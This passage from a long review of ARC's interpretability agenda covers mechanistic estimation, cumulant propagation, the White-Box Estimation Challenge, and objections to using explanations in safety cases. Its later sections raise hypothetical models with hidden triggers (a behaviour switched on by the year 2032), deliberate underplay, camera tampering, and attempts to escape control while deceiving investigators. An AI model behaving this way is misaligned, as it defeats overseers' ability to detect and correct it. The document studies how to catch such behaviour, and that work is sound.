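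Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight inputs. Keane also found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the accuracy, so an explanation could safely leave out very little.

When only two numbers are left in the sequence, the pattern of which neurons are above zero is fairly stable. Keane used this to turn the later steps of the network into a single linear formula for each pair of positions the two numbers can occupy. The network behaves quite differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

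Hilton thought an earlier version of this analysis was getting close and asked whether Keane could turn it into an estimate of the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with the linear formulas, which use the weights but don't give that estimate. They describe the network on sequences where it makes no mistakes, but the challenge is to predict how often it makes mistakes when all ten numbers are present.

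The software library *candle-mi* includes a function for scoring explanations of *AlgZoo* networks by "surprise accounting". The function runs a network on random inputs and reports how often the network's answers match an analyst's predictions, but it doesn't count any bits. The library's built-in example predictor solves the task correctly, so it would score well on any accurate network, even if nobody had looked at the weights.

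About six months after ARC published the networks, Hilton knew of no specific work on them beyond the comments on the post and ARC's own more general research. He called the progress in the comments "fairly marginal" and thought the challenge was not much closer to being solved.

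## Is beating random sampling a workable substitute?

ARC's main standard now compares an estimate deduced from a network's weights with one obtained by running the network on random inputs and averaging the results, rather than counting bits. The deduced estimate passes if it is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when its estimates were good enough. ARC has also applied this comparison to the *AlgZoo* networks.

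### What sampling can and can't do

Random sampling is hard to beat because it works on any network and its error is predictable. If you average N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of a single run divided by N. For a network that is right half the time, the variance is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give an expected squared error of 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point.

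Random sampling is poor at estimating the probability of rare events. ARC wants to train models against a detector that flags catastrophic outputs, which requires estimating how often the detector would flag one. Suppose the detector flags an output only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a flag is then 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

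The multiplication relies on the conditions being independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹². A wrong explanation can therefore cause a far larger error here than bad luck in sampling.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation always makes it possible to do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network design, there should be an estimating program that works for any setting of the weights once it receives the right explanation. For every N, the program and the explanation have to meet four conditions:

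- The program takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network N times.
- Its squared error is at most the variance of a single run divided by N.
- The length of the explanation is at most a constant multiple of the number of parameters.
- The program is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The explanation can be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read, because only the program has to use it. ARC thinks an explanation of this length is enough because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more structure than its own size.

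Hilton's circuit shows how strict the error condition can be. It always outputs TRUE, so a single random run gives exactly the right average. A program that used only the fact that the final gate is an OR would estimate 75% and fail the condition, but one that also used both patterns of gates would deduce 100% and pass.

ARC explains the intuition with a larger circuit that has 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 for 49% of the possible combinations. A simple calculation that ignores correlations predicts 50%. About 10,000 random runs are enough to notice the difference, which is too large to be chance, so something about the circuit must explain it. Several gates might share the same inputs, for example, and the explanation can then point this out.

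Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter. The circuit then has 1,024 distinct cases, and 49% could easily be luck. Given this explanation, the program could ignore the other 90 inputs and check all 1,024 cases. If it had time to check only 512, it would estimate that half of the rest output 1, which is only slightly better than sampling.

Because of cases like this, the principle is limited to matching sampling. ARC expects that a program able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit, but the principle doesn't imply this.

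### Why the explanation can't just contain the answer

As stated so far, the principle is too easy to satisfy. The explanation could be the correct average, written to many decimal places, and the program could copy it. This would meet the conditions on time, error and length without describing anything about the network.

ARC's remedy is to split the network's input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The program has to estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen context, and the explanation can't depend on which context is chosen. With a language model, c might be the opening of a document and x the rest. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, so no explanation of the permitted length could list the average for each one.

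The program's error is an average over contexts. ARC can't require accuracy on every context, because a context c might encode an arbitrary computer program, and the explanation can't describe every program in advance. But the average error can be low even when the estimate for an unusual context is bad, just as average loss can be low even when a model makes a rare mistake. A safety reviewer may care most about those unusual contexts.

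### What counts as mechanistic

If the principle did not require the program to be mechanistic, random sampling alone would satisfy it. Much of the principle's meaning therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", for which ARC has no formal definition.

In an example from ARC, a program has an explanation that suggests a network's average output is 0 and reveals nothing else. It runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling program would estimate the average at about 1, whereas a mechanistic program should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has the outputs for those 100 inputs but no structural basis for expecting the same from the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the mechanistic program may answer 1 only after receiving it.

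ARC suggests asking, as a rule of thumb, whether the method avoids random sampling, but concedes that this test isn't entirely correct. A program could avoid random sampling by running the network on a fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs and averaging the results, but this still relies on the untried inputs resembling the tried ones. Several teams in ARC's 2026 contest submitted programs much like this.

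### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* considers plain stacks of layers, each n neurons wide. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn from a bell curve. A program receives the weights of one such network and has to estimate the average of each output over these inputs without running the network.

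The method, cumulant propagation, summarises the activations in each layer by numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages. Second-order cumulants are their variances and their covariances, which measure how strongly two neurons rise and fall together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and relationships among three neurons that covariances don't capture. For a bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher orders measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

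The program starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and updates them at each step of the network. When a neuron adds up weighted inputs, the update follows simple rules. For instance, if a neuron computes 2X + 3Y, its variance is 4 times the variance of X, plus 9 times the variance of Y, plus 12 times their covariance.

The next step, ReLU, is harder. Before the first ReLU, each neuron's values follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. Replacing the negative values with zero raises the average to about 0.56 and makes the distribution lopsided. To update the other cumulants, the program approximates ReLU with a polynomial that fits it well over the values the neuron usually takes. It repeats both steps for every layer and returns the averages it calculates for the output.

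The program has to stop at a maximum order, K, because the number of cumulants grows quickly with order. At a width of 256, there are about 33,000 second-order cumulants and 2.8 million third-order ones. Ignoring the higher orders adds little error in a wide network because each neuron sums many small contributions, and such a sum is close to a bell curve even if the contributions are lopsided. The squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, so doubling the width divides the error by about 4 when K is 2 and 8 when K is 3.

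This is true only if the program takes special care with cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, since these are much larger than the others. When ARC's researchers removed this part of the method, the error stopped shrinking as width increased. ARC had proposed cumulant propagation in 2022, but according to its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it discovered these details only because it was trying to beat sampling, which is a good argument for using that standard to guide research.

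### How much faster it is

For a network of width n and a target squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's best version takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers networks of a fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials, and it requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². It also ignores constant factors, so it doesn't guarantee an advantage at any particular width.

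ARC therefore tested the method on ReLU networks. It found the true averages from about 17 billion random runs of each network. The table compares the methods' squared errors at a width of 256 when each uses the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Best versions of cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times more accurate |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times more accurate |
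| 8 | Less accurate once the program tracks fourth-order cumulants |

In some cases with four hidden layers, the method matched sampling's error using less than a hundredth of the operations. It often ran slower, though, because ARC had not optimised the code for real hardware.

The method is weaker in deeper networks because errors build up from layer to layer. ARC conjectures that the squared error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n. With K = 4, doubling the depth could multiply the squared error by 16. A wider network would compensate, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows without limit, even with random weights.

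### Estimating rare events

Matching sampling is a very weak requirement for rare events. If an event has a small probability p, N random runs estimate it with a squared error of about p/N. A program that always outputs zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. For a one-in-a-billion behaviour and a million runs, that program's typical error would be about 30 times smaller than sampling's. For a safety case, the estimate has to beat sampling by a wide margin on rare events.

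ARC's method beats random sampling on random networks. The researchers replaced the last ReLU in a network of width 256 with a test for whether the neuron's value exceeded 3, so the average output became the probability of passing the test. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 random runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The method's typical error was under 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than that threshold, and it outperformed every alternative they tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than the threshold.

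The rare event in this test is an unusually high value of a neuron whose values roughly follow a bell curve, so a good description of its ordinary values is also very informative about the extremes. The test therefore supports using the method for rare events that follow from a network's ordinary behaviour, but doesn't show that the method would find a backdoor.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

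In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on these methods. ARC allowed any technique, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. AIcrowd gave each entry the weights of random networks and a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, then measured the squared error of its estimates for the last layer. It multiplied this error by the share of the budget used, to reward methods that needed less computation. A minimum multiplier kept entries from winning with a crude estimate that used almost no computation.

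Phase 1 offered $50,000 in prizes and used networks with 32 layers of width 256. The compute budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) and the entrants' own reports give the scores below, which are from the public leaderboard in August 2026. The prizes depended on a later re-run with unseen networks.

| Phase 1 entry | Kind of method | Score in ten-millionths (lower is better) |
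|---|---|---|
| First place, by ednacob | Unpublished | 0.18 |
| Team Puffi's main entry | Refined sampling with a mechanistic correction | 0.91 |
| Entry by another team | Refined sampling | 2.9 |
| The organisers' comparison | Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| Team Puffi's other entry | Mechanistic | 16.5 |

Refined sampling clearly performed best among the published methods. It still runs the network many times but uses mathematical knowledge to choose the inputs. For example, *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator* (skibidi toilet, 2026) uses the fact that doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output. The average over all inputs is therefore a known constant times the average over all directions, so a program can replace random inputs with evenly spread directions. Four teams independently built the same set of 66,048 directions. One team proved that, in an idealised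 version of the problem, no other fixed set of that size with non-negative weights could do more than about 0.02% better.

Many entries also saved computation by skipping neurons that were rarely active. According to jamesrahenry, one entrant found that this was safe only up to a point. Skipping slightly more neurons doubled the squared error, and skipping many more made the estimate useless. Even in a random network, rarely active parts can greatly affect the average.

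The entry in the third row of the table comes from *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*. Its team spent most of its effort on a mechanistic method and at first believed that this method was winning. The team later called it "the wrong branch", a mistake that the numerical score revealed after the team's own judgement had missed it. The team's refined sampling did 2.2 times better than the organisers' plain sampling.

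The first-place entry is harder to classify because no published method accounts for its raw error, which was about five times lower than that of entries using the 66,048 directions. Two other entries had scored even better, but they disappeared from the leaderboard after a final rescoring. The published reports are also a selective sample, because prize competitors have a reason to keep good methods secret. *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions one entrant who found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented.

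For Phase 2, with $100,000 in prizes, the organisers changed the networks to be 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling" and that the new shape should make cumulant methods more competitive. Cumulant methods did become more competitive. In September, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that an entry based on cumulant propagation, ranked about tenth, did about 200 times better than sampling.

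Measurements by jamesrahenry help explain the reversal. At a width of 64, plain sampling overtook a basic mechanistic method somewhere below 24 layers. At a width of 1,024, it did so only at 48 layers or more. The two methods were about equal for the networks in Phase 1, so refined sampling could outperform the basic mechanistic method there. Neither phase therefore shows which approach is better in general.

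The public scores also don't show whether the best entries in Phase 2 were mechanistic. The leaders in September were roughly twice as good as 504aldo, who could only guess at how they worked. An entry could also combine mechanistic estimation with sampling. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*, from early in the phase, describes one that gave three-quarters of the weight to a mechanistic estimate and a quarter to sampling. That entry improved on its baseline by about 25% but scored far worse than 504aldo's later entry.

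### Can a mechanistic estimate be a black box?

ARC set aside a separate prize in each phase for the best algorithmic idea. It awards these prizes at its own discretion and is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026). A panel can award a prize by judgement, but a standard for safety evidence would need a rule that people outside ARC could apply.

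504aldo's entry shows why such a rule is hard to write. It never runs the network on sampled inputs, so it passes ARC's rule of thumb. Tracking all the fourth-order cumulants would have taken too much computation, so the program approximates some of them by multiplying the covariances by one number per layer, fitted on eight example networks. This roughly halved the error, but 504aldo, whose code was all written by the AI model Claude, doesn't know why it works.

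Another Phase 1 entrant trained a neural network on about 500,000 random networks to predict how the averages change from layer to layer. This network also used no sampling when estimating a new network, though it was trained on sampled averages. The entrant later found that the design's central component took 61% of the computation and had almost no effect on the answers. So a program can derive its estimates from the weights even when its designer doesn't understand how it works.

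### What the standard gives up

Squared error and arithmetic operations are much easier to measure than surprise. Nobody has to decide how likely a gate or a weight was to have a certain value, so the standard doesn't need a reference class. It still requires choosing distributions of inputs and contexts, and different choices could change the result. But these choices are easier to inspect, because they describe the situations in which someone wants to know how the network behaves.

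However, the standard hardly measures the length of an explanation. Any length up to a constant multiple of the number of parameters is acceptable, and a shorter explanation is no better. For the ten-parameter *AlgZoo* network, explanations of 26, 40 and 320 bits would be equally acceptable. A long list of separate facts that share a single cause would do badly in surprise accounting, but an estimating program could use it and still match sampling. This is one reason ARC considers the standard easier to meet than full understanding.

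The program also doesn't have to check that its explanation is true. ARC considers this acceptable when the explanation comes from a process that monitored the network's training, because the accuracy guarantee then covers the whole process. If the program did have to check, ARC would multiply its allowed time by the number of parameters, which is about 31 million for Pythia 31M. ARC doesn't expect that much extra time to be practical.

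This is a problem for an auditor who receives a network and an explanation from its developer. The auditor can check the program's estimates for common behaviours against random runs, but sampling can't confirm an estimate of one in a trillion. The auditor would have to trust the explanation for such rare behaviours, where a mechanistic estimate would be most useful.

### Trained networks

The results so far depend on the weights being random. ARC expects that training can make a few specific high-order cumulants much more important. Suppose training produces five neurons that are all active together only when a certain phrase appears. A program that tracks relationships among at most three neurons could miss this pattern, and tracking all groups of five would take far too much computation. ARC suspects that an explanation could identify which groups matter, and that another program could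 update the explanation after each training step.

ARC compares this plan to a mathematical proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step is updating the explanation from each stage of training to the next. So far, ARC has published results only for part of the base case.

It has also tried training a network directly on mechanistic estimates. A network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16 this way, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

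In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. The explanation describes the network as a polynomial by listing its coefficients, and the list fits within the permitted length. The program must then sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. It can do this by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but ARC was still looking for an efficient method for hidden layers that are less wide relative to the input.

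ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than the plain stacks of layers, because reusing weights can produce more complicated structure by chance. The 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo* is far smaller than the contest networks, but it is both recurrent and trained.

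## What stands between these measures and a safety case for a large model?

No one has explained a language model well enough to put its total surprise or a mechanistic estimate into a safety case. ARC plans to build the explanation while the model trains. As Winer describes in ARC's 2026 overview, a program would combine the structure recorded during training with a description of the inputs the model will receive to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. The developer would then train the model until the estimate was low enough.

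David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left after becoming very sceptical of ARC's plan, and wrote three posts about its obstacles. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the posts to readers who want to understand the objections. Christiano replied to several of these objections in 2026.

### The cost of explaining a model as it trains

The matching sampling principle only requires that a suitable explanation exist. ARC's stronger version, "train and explain", also requires that the explanation be findable. For every training program, there should be an explaining program that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining takes as long as training, the developer's costs double. ARC calls this an alignment tax (the extra cost of making a model safe) of 100%, and considers it small compared with the benefit of avoiding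 a catastrophe.

The condition allows any constant multiple, though, and a developer who would accept double the bill might refuse to pay 50 times as much. Matolcsi recalls that ARC hoped for a small percentage of the training compute. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that gradient descent, the standard training method, can find an explanation of a model as well as the model itself. ARC proposes starting with a generic explanation that has adjustable settings and using gradient descent to lower its total surprise. This is feasible only if explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, and Christiano gives that less than even odds. According to ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, there is no simple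 intuitive reason to expect this step to succeed, which makes it a natural candidate for the main technical risk.

The explaining program also must be present from the start of training, but companies often build a new product by further training an existing model. Matolcsi thinks ARC would accept that this could make its plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

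A language model is first trained to predict the next word, so an explanation of it must first account for its low loss on ordinary text. That explanation must be rich enough for later training to turn it into an explanation of something specific, such as why an assistant's code usually works. Matolcsi grants that this is possible in theory, because developers turn a general text predictor into a specialised assistant in the same way, but finds the prospect daunting.

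Christiano hopes that a model with a trillion parameters will have a single explanation, also with roughly a trillion parameters, that an estimating program could use to answer typical questions about the model. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need n bits of advice in addition to the explanation.

Since no human could read this explanation, a reviewer would have to work with the estimator's numbers. Christiano gives the example of a chess network that deliberately plays badly in certain positions. The estimator would never describe what the network is trying to do, but it would give a lower probability of winning in those positions. To catch a model attempting to escape human control, a reviewer could ask how likely it is that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. The probability should jump when the attempt begins, unless the model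 could also deceive the investigators. Christiano thinks answers to questions like this would provide most of what ARC wants, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

A trillion-number explanation fits poorly with the safety cases that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have in mind, in which the developer lists every simplification and an auditor can dispute each one. A reviewer could dispute the question, the description of the inputs or the estimator's track record, but not any particular step in the explanation.

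### Facts with no explanation inside the model

A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack". Matolcsi points out that the full reason lies outside the model, in an election and the history that led to it. Within the model, the fact that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text has no further explanation. ARC therefore can't require every regularity in a model's behaviour to be explained from the weights alone.

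If some regularities don't need an explanation, somebody has to decide which ones. A model's good behavior in every test does need one, because a model that behaved well only to pass the tests would show the same regularity. If a developer could accept it as one more brute fact from the training data, the safety case would not rule out such a model.

When Matolcsi was writing, ARC expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts too. Christiano's example is the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, which follows from the rules of chess, though nobody derives it from them. He admits the idea was worrying, because anyone who accepts the queen's value without an explanation has little basis for demanding one for the model's honesty.

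ARC has since dropped the idea. Christiano replied in 2026 that everything purely computational needs an explanation. For a chess network facing a particular opponent, an estimator should be able to deduce how much losing the queen lowers the network's chance of winning, more accurately than someone who plays out many games. Analysts may learn facts from samples only when those facts concern data from an unknown source, such as text written by people.

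This still leaves open which facts about the data an analyst may assume. Christiano says that ARC prefers the simplest facts from which the model's performance follows, and doesn't need a sharp line. "Obama follows Barack" is very simple, since naming two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 31 bits. "This model always behaves well when asked to" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it means specifying the model. The weights of even a small model like Pythia 31M take up 690 million bits. No sensible method of learning about the data would lead an analyst to assume a fact that complicated when simpler ones were available.

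Winer gives another reason to treat the model and its data differently. Gradient descent has pushed the model's parameters hard towards looking good to the developers, and possibly towards fooling them, but nothing has pushed the outside world this way. Developers can therefore safely count how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, but counting how often the model behaves well is not enough. This argument seems right for homework requests but is less convincing for inputs from attackers, who choose their words to make a model fail.

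Learning about the data and then calculating can be much more accurate than running the model on the samples. In a simple case that Winer considers, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the mean is in fact 0, and the model misbehaves whenever the input is above 3. The true rate of misbehaviour is 0.135%. An analyst with 100 samples could do one of two things:

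| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Run the model on all 100 samples and count the failures | 0.37 |
| Use the samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the rate | 0.045 |

The improvement depends on the bell curve describing the inputs correctly. If one input in a hundred came from a second group centred on 5, the true rate would be about 1.1%, but the calculation would typically give around 0.16%. A safety reviewer would care a great deal about that second group. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data, but that the problem has become a series of well-defined questions that ARC hasn't yet addressed. Christiano expects to test the approach fairly quickly once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

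### Tools, people and other agents

Some of a model's success depends on things outside it. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that Python works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation needs facts about the web and about people. According to Matolcsi, ARC usually answered that the explanation only has to include as much as the model knows about these things. But ARC also wanted to explain the model's real success rate, not the rate the model would expect, and Matolcsi never understood how to combine this goal with that answer.

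Christiano proposes learning the outside facts separately. A developer would train another model to predict important intermediate quantities, such as whether a calculator returns the right result, and use these predictions as assumptions in the explanation. He feels fairly good about this part of the plan but says it has had less attention than the others.

Other agents are harder to deal with. We can explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that it employs competent people to stock them, without knowing where they bought the food. An explanation of a powerful AI's results will probably need steps like this too. Matolcsi gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond and whose goal is to make the security cameras show it. We can explain why the cameras show a diamond by saying that the AI is competent and has this goal, but that explanation is the same whether the AI protects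 the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

The same difficulty arises if the guard builds a second AI or hires people to help. Christiano agrees that the developer then wouldn't know whether the second AI was safe, and says ARC's agenda can't promise that all future systems will be safe. A safety case for a model that can delegate work to other systems would therefore need separate arguments about those systems.

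### Where the explanatory effort goes

In 2025, ARC imagined searching for explanations with a limited compute budget. A loss function would reward explaining what mattered most, and ARC hoped the search would cover everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

In Matolcsi's example of how this could go wrong, a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but hasn't learned that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewards better explanations could therefore use up its budget finding Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the deception. Limiting the search to what the model itself understands would avoid this, but Matolcsi doubts that the phrase has a clear enough meaning. It has no clear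 meaning for the small networks that find the second-largest number.

One reply in the discussion was that training already solves a similar problem. Nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorise and which it should derive from a general rule, yet gradient descent settles this well enough. With a suitable loss, a search for explanations might settle what to explain equally well. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to allocate the model's capacity to whatever lowers the loss. The search would have to explain scheming, which may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't contribute either.

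ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophes. Suppose a weaker but trusted model can reliably judge whether an action is catastrophic, but only after reasoning for so long that checking every action would be impractical. An analyst could connect this detector to the stronger model, treat the two as one network, and look for an explanation of why the combined network almost never outputs "catastrophic". In principle, the analyst would need to explain only the parts of the model that affect this output. Matolcsi says that ARC had no plan for tracing the output back to those parts.

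Christiano replies that ARC no longer needs to rank what to explain. The explanation should include all the structure the model learned, whether or not it matters for safety. The model's behaviour also contains endless details with no structure behind them, and the estimator handles those by computing for longer, as in the circuit where only ten of the 100 inputs matter. A mechanism for deception is learned structure, so a complete explanation includes it even if nobody thought to look for it.

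Researchers must still decide which facts about the data to prioritize. Christiano proposes learning everything needed to predict the model's loss. Because the model itself learned by reducing that loss, this should cover at least everything it could have learned about the world.

The reply is coherent, but it solves the allocation problem by requiring a complete explanation. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to an earlier step. ARC can't yet fully explain even very simple networks, and Christiano says in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that explaining the *AlgZoo* networks would be a huge milestone. If the search yields only a partial explanation, as it did when ARC decoded five of sixteen neurons, somebody will again have to decide which parts to explain first.

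### Low average loss and rare harm

An explanation can account for nearly all of a model's average loss and still miss a rare, dangerous behaviour. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The dangerous behaviour could then happen every day, but before 2032 it has almost no effect on the loss, and testers would see it only if they thought of faking the date.

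A change like this in the inputs can turn a negligible probability into a serious one. If no input is more than r times as likely in use as it was in testing, then

probability of harm in use ≤ r × probability of harm in testing.

Suppose an estimator puts the probability in testing at one in a trillion. If r is a million, the probability in use is at most one in a million, which might be acceptable. For the 2032 model, r is enormous because hardly any test inputs contain that date. The developer would need either an absurdly low estimate or a separate estimate for inputs that mention 2032, which requires already suspecting the date.

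Hilton suggests refining a general explanation until it concentrates on rare events, by analogy with fine-tuning, in which developers train a general model further for one task. The first stage is to search for the explanation of the model's overall loss with the lowest total surprise. Since the loss depends on nearly everything the model does, this should encourage a rich explanation. The second stage is to adjust that explanation using a new objective for the rare event.

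For the 2032 model, the first stage would probably explain how the model works out the date, because dates matter in ordinary text. It would also explain how the model writes code or persuades people. The second stage would only have to find the connection that switches the model from one behaviour to another. A reader of Hilton's suggestion compared this to conditional description length, which counts only the bits needed beyond what you already have. If the general explanation takes 500 million bits and the connection takes 10,000, the length measured in the second stage is 10,000 bits instead of 500,010,000, so the connection no longer looks negligible.

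This helps with the accounting, but the connection is inactive on almost every input, so somebody still has to find it in the weights. The second stage also needs a definition of the event. Hilton said that, for rare events, ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting. The experiments in *Low probability estimation* used language models with one to four layers. ARC later succeeded in estimating rare events on random networks, but nobody had trained those networks to hide anything.

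An estimate can also be too inaccurate to be useful. If the estimator's typical error is one in a million, an estimate of one in a billion gives little reason to believe that the true figure is below one in a million. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi said this was one of the objections that worried them most.

A proof avoids this problem because it bounds the probability and can't leave out a rare mechanism. But it can only establish a property when both the property and the set or distribution of inputs are precisely specified. The claim "the model never deceives its users" is not precise enough to prove, unlike "the network outputs the largest of the four numbers."

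A developer could try to make the second statement precise with two more networks, one that generates typical requests from random numbers and another that flags catastrophic outputs. The probability that the model's answer to a generated request is flagged is then a purely mathematical quantity. But the developer would have to train the generator on real data, as a participant in the discussion of Matolcsi's post pointed out, so the uncertainty about real users would only move from the model to the generator. Even with a perfect generator, structureless error would probably compound enough to make the proved bound useless for a large model.

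### What a reviewer would have to accept

Suppose a company wants to sell a coding assistant, and its safety case has to show that the assistant deliberately inserts a security flaw in at most one in a billion requests. The claims and figures below are invented. All the claims need a reliable way to decide whether a flaw is deliberate, and a reason to think that the requests in the analysis resemble those that customers and attackers will send. Each claim also needs premises of its own.

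With loss recovered, the company might claim:

> Our explanation recovers 97% of the loss on ten million requests, and none of the explained parts inserts flaws deliberately.

A reviewer would have to accept that:

- The baseline is fair, and 97% is high enough for that baseline.
- The analysts have correctly identified what every explained part does.
- The remaining 3% doesn't contain a mechanism for inserting flaws.

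The last premise comes close to assuming the conclusion, and would do so even at a much higher score.

A claim based on description length might be:

> Our explanation takes two billion bits. It is the shortest we found that reproduces the model's activations to within 1%, and no part of it inserts flaws deliberately.

The premises are similar, with more choices for the reviewer to check:

- The company chose a sensible code and precision for the numbers.
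- Nothing dangerous depends on the 1% that the explanation doesn't reproduce.
- If a much shorter explanation exists, it wouldn't change the conclusion.
- The analysts have correctly identified what every part does.

The company could make a stronger claim if it had a proof:

> We have proved that our checking program flags at most one in a billion of the assistant's answers to requests from our generator.

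Here the general premises about deliberate flaws and realistic requests become premises about the checking program and the generator. The reviewer would also have to accept that:

- The proof covers the weights that the company will actually deploy, including the rounding in their arithmetic.
- The software that checked the proof works correctly.

The difficulty is producing the proof at all, even though the explanation behind it doesn't have to be true. The 95.3% bound for the networks that find the largest of four numbers leaves 4.7% of inputs uncertified, which is 47 million times the one-in-a-billion failure rate that this claim allows.

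With surprise accounting, the claim would compare two totals:

> Our explanation of the assistant's performance has a total surprise of 600 million bits, and training applied at least 650 million bits of optimization. According to this explanation, fewer than one in a billion answers contain a deliberate flaw.

Its premises are much harder to check:

- The reference class doesn't contain part of the explanation.
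- The 650 million bits is a true lower limit on the optimization. The storage size of the weights is only an upper limit.
- Gowers's principle about coincidences holds for trained networks.
- The explanation covers rare mechanisms as well as ordinary performance.

The fourth premise doesn't follow from the first three, because an explanation could pass the threshold and still attribute a few odd answers to chance when a hidden trigger caused them. The company would need something like the second stage of Hilton's proposal to support the fourth premise.

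A claim that used a mechanistic estimate could leave out the bits:

> Our estimator puts the probability of a deliberate flaw at one in a trillion. On 1,000 questions that we could check by running the assistant, the estimator was more accurate than sampling.

For this claim, the reviewer would have to accept that:

- A program watched the whole of training and recorded all the structure that matters for this question.
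- The company has not changed the record or the estimator in its own favour.
- The estimator is as reliable for a one-in-a-trillion event as it was on the 1,000 questions.

The last premise is awkward for ARC. Winer's rule of thumb for a mechanistic method is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A reviewer who trusts the estimator because of its track record makes the same kind of assumption about the estimator. To avoid it, the reviewer would need a theoretical reason to trust the estimate, such as a demonstrated version of the "train and explain" principle that also covers very rare events.

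### Forecasts and priorities

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, make the methods work for models trained on real data, and use the explanations to make good mechanistic estimates, including for questions that sampling can't answer.

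Paul Christiano considers ARC's approach a good bet because it would serve as a backup. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. If ARC's approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

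Matolcsi puts the chance of full success at about 0%, while conceding that this may sound overconfident. Matolcsi recalls that people at ARC usually said 10–20%. These figures are personal judgements that neither Christiano nor Matolcsi derives from a calculation. Matolcsi thinks the work has a decent chance of producing a useful technique, as earlier interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders.

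Two of the largest AI companies have moved their interpretability teams away from seeking complete explanations, starting with Google DeepMind. Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the DeepMind team had turned over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to solving problems on the critical path to safe AI, using experiments to measure its progress.

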